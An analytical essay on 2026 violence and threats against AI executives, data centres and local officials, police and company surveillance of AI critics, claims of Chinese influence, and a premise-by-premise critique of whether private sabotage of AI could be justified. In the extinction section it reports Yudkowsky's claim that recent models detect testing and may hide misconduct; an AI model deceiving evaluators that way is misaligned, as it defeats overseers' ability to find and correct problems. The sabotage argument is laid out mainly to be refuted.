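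Voters in Festus, Missouri, replaced every incumbent up for re-election after the council approved a data centre. Politicians have responded to such opposition. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law that makes large data centres pay the full cost of their power, and governors of both parties have paused incentives for the industry. Similar campaigns exist abroad. In *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), the Soufan Center, a research group that studies political violence, describes Malaysia's first protest at a data centre construction site, in February 2026, and legal challenges in the Spanish region of Aragon. In Spain, as in much of the United States, people seem angrier with elected officials than with technology companies.

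By early August 2026, US police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centres (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). Most had acted peacefully and broken only minor rules, so it would be a mistake to count their arrests as signs of extremism. Many were not even engaged in civil disobedience, since a resident whom officers remove from a council meeting may not have intended to break the law.

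### The attacks of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the City-County Council in Indianapolis, while he slept. Gibson had supported a data centre in his district, and the attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers". Neither the Soufan Center's account in May nor the Miami Herald's in June names a suspect. The note does not show whether the attacker objected to AI or to having a large industrial building nearby.

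Four days later a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It caused little damage and hurt nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman, and that he carried a document in which he called for the killing of AI executives and investors and asked others to join him. He also warned in the document that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman's Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026).

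The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under US law. The US attorney said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California has also charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Rodriguez of the Associated Press.

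His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. On 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which replaces a trial with treatment, but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. None of these hearings decided whether he was guilty, and the law presumes him innocent.

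The defence's and the prosecution's accounts could both be partly true. A person in a psychotic episode can still choose his target based on ideas he has read, and the writings that prosecutors attribute to the defendant concern a fear that many sane people share. But if the defence is right, the case is weaker evidence that those ideas lead to violence.

In a second incident, early on 12 April, someone in a passing car apparently fired a shot near Altman's home. The evidence that this was another attack on him is poor, though many headlines described it as one. In the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting* (2026), officers said only that a car with two people in it had driven past a residence around the time of the possible shooting. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, then released them, and prosecutors had not formally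 charged either when Metro Weekly reported on the case that month. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted his home. Unless new evidence appears, the incident should not count as an attack on AI.

### Threats to officials

In May 2026 the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned at a board meeting. "I can't take it anymore. The threats," she said. The dispute was over a data centre with a planned power demand of 1.4 gigawatts, part of the Stargate construction programme of OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The board had at first sided with opponents and voted against rezoning farmland for the data centre. The parties then settled, construction went ahead and residents tried to recall board members.

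In one of the messages that the Miami Herald describes as death threats, the sender wished that board members would die of Lyme disease. This is abusive but not obviously a threat to use force, so it may fall outside the definition of vigilantism. Such a message can still help drive an official from her post. Threats are easy to make, and in Saline Township they changed who held public office without anyone carrying them out, though they did not stop the data centre.

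Such messages appear to be spreading. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats to local officials across the United States in September. Clara Broekaert, an analyst at the Soufan Center, says that online threats against AI infrastructure and the people involved in it have risen sharply since early 2024, and that they increasingly name the officials who approve projects. In its survey of social media, the centre found that sabotage of data centres was the most common kind of threat and that violent comments were a small but growing share of the total. The centre published no totals, so the size of the increase is unclear.

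### Later incidents in 2026

In June, US authorities charged five people with conspiracy to murder over an alleged plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The Miami Herald reported that, according to prosecutors, one suspect had joined an online group whose members complained about data centres using up local water supplies, government corruption, officials' handling of the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and US support for Israel. Anger about data centres has therefore reached people who were allegedly planning violence for other reasons too. But it would be misleading to call this an anti-AI plot, because data centres were only one of several complaints and the alleged target was a crowd that included government figures, not an AI company.

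In September, vandals in Montreal smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at a building of Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, and damaged the nearby building of an AI company. One slogan called on people to burn data centres. Police described damage to windows and walls, although the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti*, suggests that the vandals wrecked a laboratory. Police believed from their first enquiries that about ten people took part. They questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

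Mila is an odd target for anyone who fears human extinction from AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The vandals may not have known this, or they may have objected to all AI research. The Earth Liberation Front made a similar mistake when it burned a laboratory in the false belief that genetic engineering was taking place there.

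Motive is even less certain in an Arizona case. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that a grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man over an explosion in June at an electrical substation that supplies a data centre. His trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027. The report states no motive, and people damage electrical equipment for many reasons unrelated to AI. Counting every incident near a data centre would exaggerate the amount of anti-AI violence.

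People have also vandalised driverless taxis in several US cities, and activists in San Francisco have temporarily immobilised them as a protest tactic. The Soufan Center regards this earlier opposition to autonomous machines as sporadic and largely symbolic. The cars are easy to find and belong to a large technology company, but stopping one does not affect the development of advanced AI.

### Lone attackers and loose networks

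| Incident in 2026 | People involved | Known link to an organisation | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shots at Ron Gibson's home | Unknown | None | A note against data centres |
| Firebombing of Sam Altman's home | One man charged | He had joined a lawful campaign for a pause | Writings about extinction that prosecutors attribute to him |
| Threats in Saline Township | Unknown | None | A dispute over one project |
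| Alleged White House plot | Five people charged, others at large | An online group | Several grievances, including data centres |
| Vandalism in Montreal | About ten people, according to police | Unknown | Graffiti against AI and data centres |

Only the Montreal vandals look like an organised group that acted against AI. They attacked property, and ten people could have arranged one night of vandalism without forming a lasting organisation. Nothing known about the other cases suggests that the suspects had a common leader, a shared programme or contact with each other.

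The man accused of attacking Altman had previously joined a group that wants to pause AI development, according to the Soufan Center, and had often posted on its online forum. The group distanced itself from the attack, as did many other organisations critical of AI. One member's alleged violence is weak evidence about a lawful group, because a campaign that thousands of people can join online will attract some who are unstable or violent. They may discuss their fears there but form their plans elsewhere.

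Lone attackers can still be dangerous, as Kaczynski showed by killing three people without belonging to any organisation. Byman and Margolis (2026), in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, conclude that the terrorist threat inside the United States comes mainly from individuals and loose networks, whose ideologies are often obscure or mixed. Anti-AI violence fits this pattern. A movement of this sort has no leader whom police can arrest or campaigners can persuade.

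The Zizians do not belong in a record of attacks on AI, although accounts of AI-related violence sometimes include them. This small group grew out of the Bay Area's rationalist community, whose members try to improve their reasoning and often worry about AI. The Soufan Center (2025) describes the Zizians as a cult-like group that mixes veganism, anarchism, transhumanism (the wish to enhance human beings through technology) and extreme versions of rationalist ideas, and connects them to six violent deaths. The dead include a landlord, a US Border Patrol agent and the parents of one of the group's associates. None of the known disputes behind these deaths concerned an AI company or its machines.

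### What the opponents want

The attackers' motives differ, and so do the concessions that might satisfy them. A resident who is worried about her water supply or electricity bill may be content if the company builds elsewhere, uses less water or pays for its own power. Those concerns dominate the local campaigns and probably motivated the threats in Saline Township. A person who expects AI to kill everyone would be satisfied only by a halt to dangerous development everywhere, because moving a data centre would not reduce the danger. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings reflect this fear, as do Stop AI's lawful and unlawful protests.

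Fear of losing work, which motivated the Yorkshire croppers and the Swing rioters, is common in online comments about AI but does not clearly explain any of the attacks in the table. The Soufan Center found that people often combine it with anger at corporations and concentrated wealth. Fear of job loss may become a clearer motive if AI replaces many more workers. However, the machine-breakers of 1811 and 1830 attacked machines they could see doing their jobs, and an office worker replaced by a model has no such machine in front of her.

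Surveillance is also a grievance, as it was for CLODO in the 1980s, and so is war. The wars in Gaza and Iran have started a worldwide argument about AI that helps armies choose targets. None of the 2026 cases clearly had either motive. Some people reject industrial technology altogether, as Kaczynski did, and would object to a data centre even if it ran on clean power and eliminated no jobs.

Natalie Kerby, of the research group AI Forensics, thinks data centres attract so much opposition because they bring several of these concerns together in one place. This helps lawful campaigns, since neighbours who agree on little else can oppose the same building. It also makes attacks harder to interpret, because a slogan against data centres could come from a farmer, an anarchist or somebody who fears human extinction.

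### Grievance, ideology and new causes

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, explains the attacks mainly through grievances. He told *Newsweek* that opposition to AI is "better understood as a grievance structure than a movement", because the same complaints can motivate the far right, the far left and environmental extremists. He traces these grievances to AI's effects on the economy, state power and people's personal lives. He says violence becomes more likely when people feel a tangible harm and believe they have no lawful way to object.

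Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI has introduced an "accountability gap". Someone who loses a welfare payment because of an automated assessment may find that no official decided to refuse it. Programmers, managers and a model each contributed, and nobody seems responsible. He argues that people then direct their anger at whoever or whatever is visible, such as an executive, a councillor or a building. He also predicts a "substitution effect", in which attackers turn to local officials, who usually have no guards, as companies protect their executives better.

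Local officials are exposed, but there is little evidence that attackers target them as substitutes for better-protected executives. The shots at Gibson's home came four days before the firebombing of Altman's, so the attack on Altman cannot have pushed anyone towards Gibson. Companies had begun to improve their executives' security earlier, after a gunman killed the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. But a simpler explanation is that Gibson was the obvious person to blame, because he had supported the data centre that the attacker apparently opposed. The evidence for an accountability gap is also weak. Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a list of executives and investors, which suggests that he had no trouble deciding who was responsible.

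The claim about closed channels fits some places better than others. In Saline Township, opponents won a vote and construction went ahead anyway, which could well persuade people that voting was pointless. In Festus, opponents replaced their councillors, and across the country opponents blocked or delayed dozens of projects in three months. People who fear extinction have had less success, since no government has agreed to halt advanced AI. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, violence should be more common among opponents who keep losing. Five incidents are too few to test this, and he presents his theory as a framework for further research, not a forecast.

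In *Stop the Machines*, Mauro Lubrano puts more weight on ideology, tracing anti-technology extremism through insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. Followers of these movements give different reasons for destroying technology, but all see it as one vast machine whose parts support each other, so they conclude that reform is useless and that people must dismantle all of it. Lubrano told The National (2025) that job disruption and AI's demands on power grids could help such groups win over parts of the far left and far right. He also expected data centres to become targets.

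This account fits the man whom police detained in Rome in spring 2026 over plans allegedly influenced by Kaczynski, but it fits most of the American cases poorly. People can fear that a future AI will kill everyone without opposing technology in general, and many who have this fear work with computers. Writing a note against data centres does not imply opposition to industrial society either. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), by the researcher Jordyn Abrams, distinguishes people whose final goal is to destroy a technology from extremists who add complaints about technology to some other cause. The alleged White House plotters would belong to the second group.

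If grievances matter most, violence should increase when jobs are lost, electricity prices rise or the public has less chance of being heard, and governments can reduce it by dealing with those problems. If ideology matters most, a few committed people will carry on whatever governments concede. The threats to local officials so far fit Veilleux-Lepage's grievance explanation better. Neither explanation accounts very well for the attack on Altman, because its alleged motive was a prediction rather than a harm the attacker had suffered. Veilleux-Lepage does include civilisational risk among the grievances about state power, but that is a very broad use of the term.

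*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the anti-AI violence so far with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. It takes more than a few attacks to form such a cause. The Earth Liberation Front became one when separate cells began to use the same name and pursue the same aims. The 2026 attacks have no common name, and their aims range from blocking a single building to preventing human extinction.

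Some signs suggest that a cause could form. After the attack on Altman, the Soufan Center found a limited but noticeable number of messages supporting the attacker, though far fewer than after the UnitedHealthcare killing. Abrams also cites a survey that found a strong association between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. The fear may not produce the support, since distrust of institutions could lead to both. Far more people tell researchers that violence may be justified than commit it. By March 2026, 833 local groups were campaigning against data centres, and only a handful of attacks are known from that year, so even a large rise in violence would involve a tiny fraction of AI's opponents.

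## How police and companies classify and watch opponents of AI

US police intelligence units described opposition to AI as a security threat months before the attacks of April 2026. On 4 December 2025, analysts at the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, part of the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote in a bulletin that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. The centre is one of the country's fusion centres, where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. Most opened after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

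To prevent the next attack, police have to find a few dangerous people among a very large number who post angrily, attend meetings and break no law. The label agencies give the larger group affects how many of its members they watch.

### A new kind of extremist

In May 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres. The Debrief says WIRED relied partly on freedom-of-information requests, though some press accounts called the documents leaked. WIRED found the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism" in no public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism, which suggests the category is fairly new, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into...*.

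Analysts at the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that disruption from AI over the next five years could fuel large protests "that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". They cited the arrest and trial of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of the Zizians, which is a poor example because that group is not known to have attacked AI companies. A fusion centre in Western Pennsylvania listed foreign states, criminals, "homegrown violent extremists" and environmental extremists as possible attackers of data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'*. That list is so broad that it gives officers little help in deciding whom to watch.

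In September 2025 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which directs the Justice Department and other agencies to investigate political violence, focusing on groups whose views it describes as "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". The civil liberties group Defending Rights & Dissent objects in *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) that the memorandum treats political speech as a precursor to terrorism. The group also points out that the FBI spied on Martin Luther King Jr. and on opponents of the Vietnam War, and that in the 1980s it investigated critics of US military aid to El Salvador as international terrorists.

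The memorandum may have encouraged agencies to take an interest in critics of AI, but no press account shows that it created the category. Fusion centres had long treated protest movements this way. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) mentions earlier warnings about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines. In Hedges' *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'* (2026), the investigative journalist Daniel Boguslaw, who has read many of the unpublished reports, argues that the security agencies need new kinds of terrorist to sustain themselves.

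### What the analysts treated as warning signs

The Philadelphia bulletin is the easiest of these documents to assess, because the news site The Intercept published it. Its section on data centres takes up about three of its 13 pages. The analysts said they relied on news articles, a journal article and DHS reports drawn from public sources. They had "medium confidence" that data centres in the region could face physical or cyber threats, but admitted having no specific information about any plan to attack one.

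In some of the posts the analysts cited, people on a local anti-capitalist blog and other sites discussed burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives. The analysts also cited a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. They described "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly, so they were treating the exercise of a right as a sign of danger. A police spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments were not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct" (*Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could...*, 2026).

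The analysts were right that some opponents would turn violent, but they were less accurate about the targets. In April 2026, a gunman attacked a councillor's home in Indianapolis and a firebomber attacked an executive's home in San Francisco. The analysts' bulletin was about crowds outside building sites in Philadelphia, so it would not have helped protect either man.

The WIRED documents show a similar mixture. One report listed photography and observing a site's security among its indicators of suspicious activity, according to AI Directory. Fusion centres also monitored town halls and budget committee and school board meetings where residents complained about data centres. Officials had speakers removed or arrested at data centre hearings in at least six states, the Miami Herald reports, citing WIRED. One person was removed or arrested for exceeding the speaking time by a few seconds.

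Some of the material came from SITE Intelligence and similar private firms, which monitor online posts for police customers and circulated bulletins about hostility to technology. These firms may find threats that an overworked police department would miss. But their business is selling warnings, and a customer who receives only the worst posts cannot tell how rare they are.

### Arguments for and against watching early

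The argument for early monitoring is strongest for lone attackers, because they have no organisation that police could infiltrate and a public post may be the only warning. The rise in online threats against local officials makes such warnings more valuable. But an analyst who searches for angry posts by strangers has much weaker evidence than Stop AI's members had in November 2025, when they warned police about a former colleague.

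Screening hostile comments for threats flags mostly harmless people when few of the people posting them are dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people post hostile comments about data centres and ten of them are planning violence. An excellent screening method that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags would be dangerous. Real methods are probably much worse. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that suspicious activity reports are "incredibly unreliable" and let officers "inject their own biases".

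False alarms matter because other agencies act on them. Between December 2022 and May 2023, authorities in Georgia obtained at least 17 arrest warrants against people linked to protests over a police training centre near Atlanta. In sworn statements, officers said that DHS had classified the protest group as domestic violent extremists. DHS had never done so, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023). The warrants covered protesters, a legal observer and three people who ran a bail fund. The fund blames DHS for using the language of extremism loosely in material it sends to tens of thousands of officers.

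Monitoring may also deter people from speaking. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. No one knows whether residents have stayed away from data centre hearings for a similar reason. The claim that surveillance pushes peaceful critics towards violence is plausible if Veilleux-Lepage is right that people turn violent when they see no lawful way to object. But nothing known about the 2026 suspects suggests that police attention provoked any of them.

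### When speech becomes a crime

US law sets a high bar for punishing speech about violence. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish someone for advocating force or law-breaking only if the speaker intends to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court overturned the conviction of a protester who had said, as police cleared a street, that the crowd would take it later, because talk of illegal action at some indefinite time was not incitement.

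The Constitution does not protect "true threats" either, which the Court described in *Virginia v. Black* (2003) as statements that convey a serious intention to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the threat. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors have had to prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence. Exaggeration is not a true threat. In 1969 the Court reversed the conviction of a young man who had told a rally in 1966 that if the army ever gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court called the remark political hyperbole.

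Three invented cases show how much the category of anti-technology extremism adds to these rules.

Residents who campaign against a data centre have an obvious reason to photograph its building site, and doing so from the pavement is lawful. Under the national standard for suspicious activity reports, photography is generally protected, and police should report it only if specific facts suggest it is not innocent. Opposition to the data centre is not such a fact, though a recent threat against the site by the same person might be.

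If a forum user praises the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, the post is usually protected, because praise for a past crime neither urges an imminent crime nor announces a new one. Police may still read the post if it is public, since *Brandenburg* limits what the government can punish and barely addresses what officers can read. They could reasonably look again if the user began writing about a named executive's movements. Opening a file on everyone who approved of the post would mostly catch people who will never act on that approval.

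In the last case, someone writes to a councillor that he will shoot her if she votes for a rezoning. That is a true threat and a crime, and police should investigate it at once. They would do the same in any other dispute, so they don't need a theory of extremism to justify it. The Lyme disease message in Saline Township, by contrast, expressed a hope rather than an intention.

Of these cases, the label therefore matters most for the photographer and least where police have the best reason to act. It can still help analysts compare cases and notice when attackers copy one another. For this they need records of crimes and threats, and have little use for a list of people who spoke at a budget meeting.

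### Companies that watch activists

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so companies face fewer legal obstacles to keeping files on their critics. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists. Other outlets repeated the story, including Cybernews and Common Dreams (*Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*).

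Two Anthropic security managers were interviewed on a podcast in 2025 with the head of Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks. One manager said that Samdesk had given his team about an hour's notice that protesters had brought forward a demonstration near a visiting executive. The team took the executive in through a hotel's service entrance. The other manager said the goal was to move from reacting to "predictive and preventative threat engagement". In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to track global threats "including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and espionage by foreign states.

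Anthropic did not answer the *Prospect*'s questions. It had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone's behaviour is escalating. According to the *Journal*, the company was tracking several people before it reported incidents involving them to the police.

This evidence shows that Anthropic follows protests near its staff and keeps records on some individuals. It does not show how many of them are peaceful activists, or that the company can predict crimes. "Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's term, not Anthropic's. Avoiding a demonstration is ordinary security work, and the company has reason to worry after the attack on Altman. The job advertisement is harder to defend, because it lists activism next to terrorism without specifying violent activism.

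A man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic alerted the San Francisco police but, citing its own policy, refused to show them the messages. The man later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. It is hard to judge whether his words were a threat. They resemble those of the young man at the 1966 rally, but he said he already had the rifle, and it is unclear whether a message typed to a chatbot conveys a threat to anyone. Reporting him was defensible, but withholding the messages was less so because officers could not judge whether he was serious without them.

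Companies and the government may soon share more of this information. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure, as dams and hospitals are, because so many other essential services now depend on it. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites sources who say the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of AI's critics. Sharing information more easily could increase surveillance. But data centres do need protection from hackers and saboteurs, and more surveillance would not prove that surveillance had been the main purpose.

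### The claim that China is behind the opposition

Some of the industry's supporters argue that much of the opposition to data centres is foreign. In spring 2026 AI industry groups showed reporters social media posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", which had 44,000 followers and repeatedly criticised data centres, was run from Bangladesh. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that the groups suspected China and countries close to it, but admitted they could not say how many posts came from there. Several of the posts repeated real news stories. An account's location is also poor evidence of who is behind it, since people in many countries run pages about American politics for the advertising money.

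Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a huge data centre in Utah, said his staff had found two "cells" in the state working for the Chinese government. One was the non-profit Alliance for a Better Utah, which he reportedly said had received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. The non-profit's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in earlier years, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Both organisations denied the accusation.

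There is better evidence that China has tried to join the debate online. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The users posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons about rising electricity bills. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such operations, said the debate had already existed and he saw no sign that the operation had succeeded. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people blamed China for the opposition to them, so its finding that the campaign had little effect is more credible than a claim of success would have been. The research firm Graphika separately linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to a Chinese operation called Spamouflage, according to Radio Big Boy (2026).

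In August 2026 the social network X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a Chinese bot farm, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy. X did not say how many people had seen the posts and did not answer questions for Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had attracted no response. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, as quoted in TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Linvill also thought this was the campaign OpenAI had described in June, so the two announcements should not count as separate evidence.

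Critics of the theory point out that nearly all the reports of Chinese propaganda come from companies with an interest in building data centres. They also cite polls such as a University of Pennsylvania survey, which found that opposition to new local data centres had risen by 12 percentage points since February and March, to 61 percent in early August. A few dozen posts that almost nobody read in January cannot explain that rise. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta concludes that China is exploiting American opposition it did not create, as she says influence operations usually do. Linvill said he could not rule out that China is also secretly paying some campaigners, but nobody has produced evidence of it.

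The theory has nevertheless influenced politicians. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the debate, and on 14 September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. Two days later the department reminded the public that people who act for a foreign power must register with the government. Klippenstein (2026) interprets this as a threat against opponents of AI in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*. The notice mentions no particular protests, and a law firm's summary, *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, describes it as a general reminder about acting for foreign interests. The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers only people who act at a foreign principal's order or request, under its direction or control, or as its agent in some similar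 sense. A resident who opposes a data centre for her own reasons is therefore not a foreign agent, even if the Chinese government also wants it cancelled.

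## Can private sabotage of AI be justified?

Police and companies watch critics of AI partly because some of those critics expect it to kill everyone, and a person who expects that might conclude that he may use force to prevent it. Most of the people who spell this reasoning out reject it. Some want to refute it, and others want to show that anyone who warns of extinction is committed to it. The argument has five premises:

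1. Advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.
2. Lawful means will not stop it in time.
3. Disabling some hardware, or some company, would lower the risk.
4. The harm done would be smaller than the harm averted.
5. In those circumstances, a private person may act without legal authority.

The argument needs all five. A person can therefore be certain of the first and still reject the conclusion.

### How likely extinction is

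Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has defended the first premise for longer than almost anyone. He summarized his case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026), after the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. He argues that engineers train a model without understanding what its hundreds of billions of weights do. Learning to control a machine far cleverer than its makers would take trial and error, as most engineering does, but the first serious failure could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. He adds that recent models often detect when they are being tested and may try to hide misconduct, so their makers might not learn of a problem until too late.

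Many specialists take this danger seriously but think it much less likely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a reason to trust their low figures less but does not show that extinction is likely.

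A supporter of sabotage could reply that extinction does not have to be likely for sabotage to be justified. About eight billion people are alive, so an act that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, even if the total risk were only 5 percent. But an act that raised the chance by the same amount would cause as many deaths on average. The size of the stakes makes it enormously important whether sabotage lowers or raises the risk, but it is not evidence of which it does. Weakening the first premise in this way therefore makes the argument depend more on the third.

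### Whether lawful means have failed

The best evidence for the second premise is how AI companies behave when legislators try to regulate them. Altman has called for democratic control of AI, but Casey Newton's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* (Platformer, 2026) lists occasions when OpenAI resisted it. The company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for the most advanced models, which the governor then vetoed. It lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a campaigner for SB 53, a California transparency bill, and it backed an Illinois bill that would protect AI companies from liability for some serious harms.

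Companies in most industries fight regulation, and they often lose. The AI Act became law in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Neither bans superintelligence, so someone who wants a ban can still say that legislators have failed, but campaigners have been asking for a ban for only a few years.

Yudkowsky thinks law can still work, and his main precedent is nuclear weapons. Diplomats greatly slowed their spread through treaties and inspections, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s had believed that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring them. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this system despite their hostility. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the system came after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had shown the danger. If governments need a comparable shock before they act on AI, and Yudkowsky is right that the first disaster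 could be the last, they may act too late.

The words "in time" also weaken the case for sabotage. If a catastrophe is one year away, a treaty is unlikely, but sabotage would also have to work within that year. If it is fifteen years away, campaigners have time to change the law. If attacks turn politicians against the whole cause, they make the second premise more likely to be true.

### Whether stopping one company would help

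Yudkowsky rejects the third premise. He argues that a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, because a machine built in Iceland could kill people in California as easily as one built there. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down tomorrow, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cannot meet demand, so competitors would buy whatever chips a ruined company no longer needed. Losing any one researcher would make little difference, since somebody else would have the same idea a few months later.

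He contrasts this with climate change, where preventing one coal-fired power station means slightly less carbon dioxide and slightly less warming. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would also be less than 5 percent, since research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

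He thinks an international treaty could work. It would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and states would enforce it, by military means as a last resort. He accepts that this is force, but says it is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A company can avoid it by obeying a known rule, but nobody can know how to avoid offending every stranger who might own a weapon.

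One argument for sabotage is that delay has value. If companies need two years to build a dangerous system and governments need two and a half to agree on a treaty, a six-month delay could determine whether the treaty arrives in time. But the saboteur would have to delay the whole industry, not just one company, without also delaying the treaty. Sabotage might also give the lead to a less careful developer.

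Another reply is that fear of attack could deter AI developers even if the damage itself does not stop them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that Altman's attacker may have hoped to make the race for AI less attractive, since executives who want money and prestige do not want to die violently. Fear of arson did deter Kent farmers from using threshing machines, but AI companies have far more to gain from their hardware and can afford guards.

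However, the argument that partial measures are useless seems too broad, because it also counts against a lawful campaign to stop one data centre. Yudkowsky accepts that such a campaign will not prevent extinction, but lawful local victories can build support for national and then international rules. Anyone who condemns sabotage but approves of local campaigns has to show that attacks do not build support in the same way.

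### Violent and peaceful campaigns

Yudkowsky says statistics show that non-violent movements succeed more often. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Mainly non-violent campaigns achieved their aim 53 percent of the time, and mainly violent ones 26 percent. They attributed the difference largely to participation. The average non-violent campaign had about 200,000 members, some 150,000 more than the average violent one, because more people are willing to join a march than an armed group.

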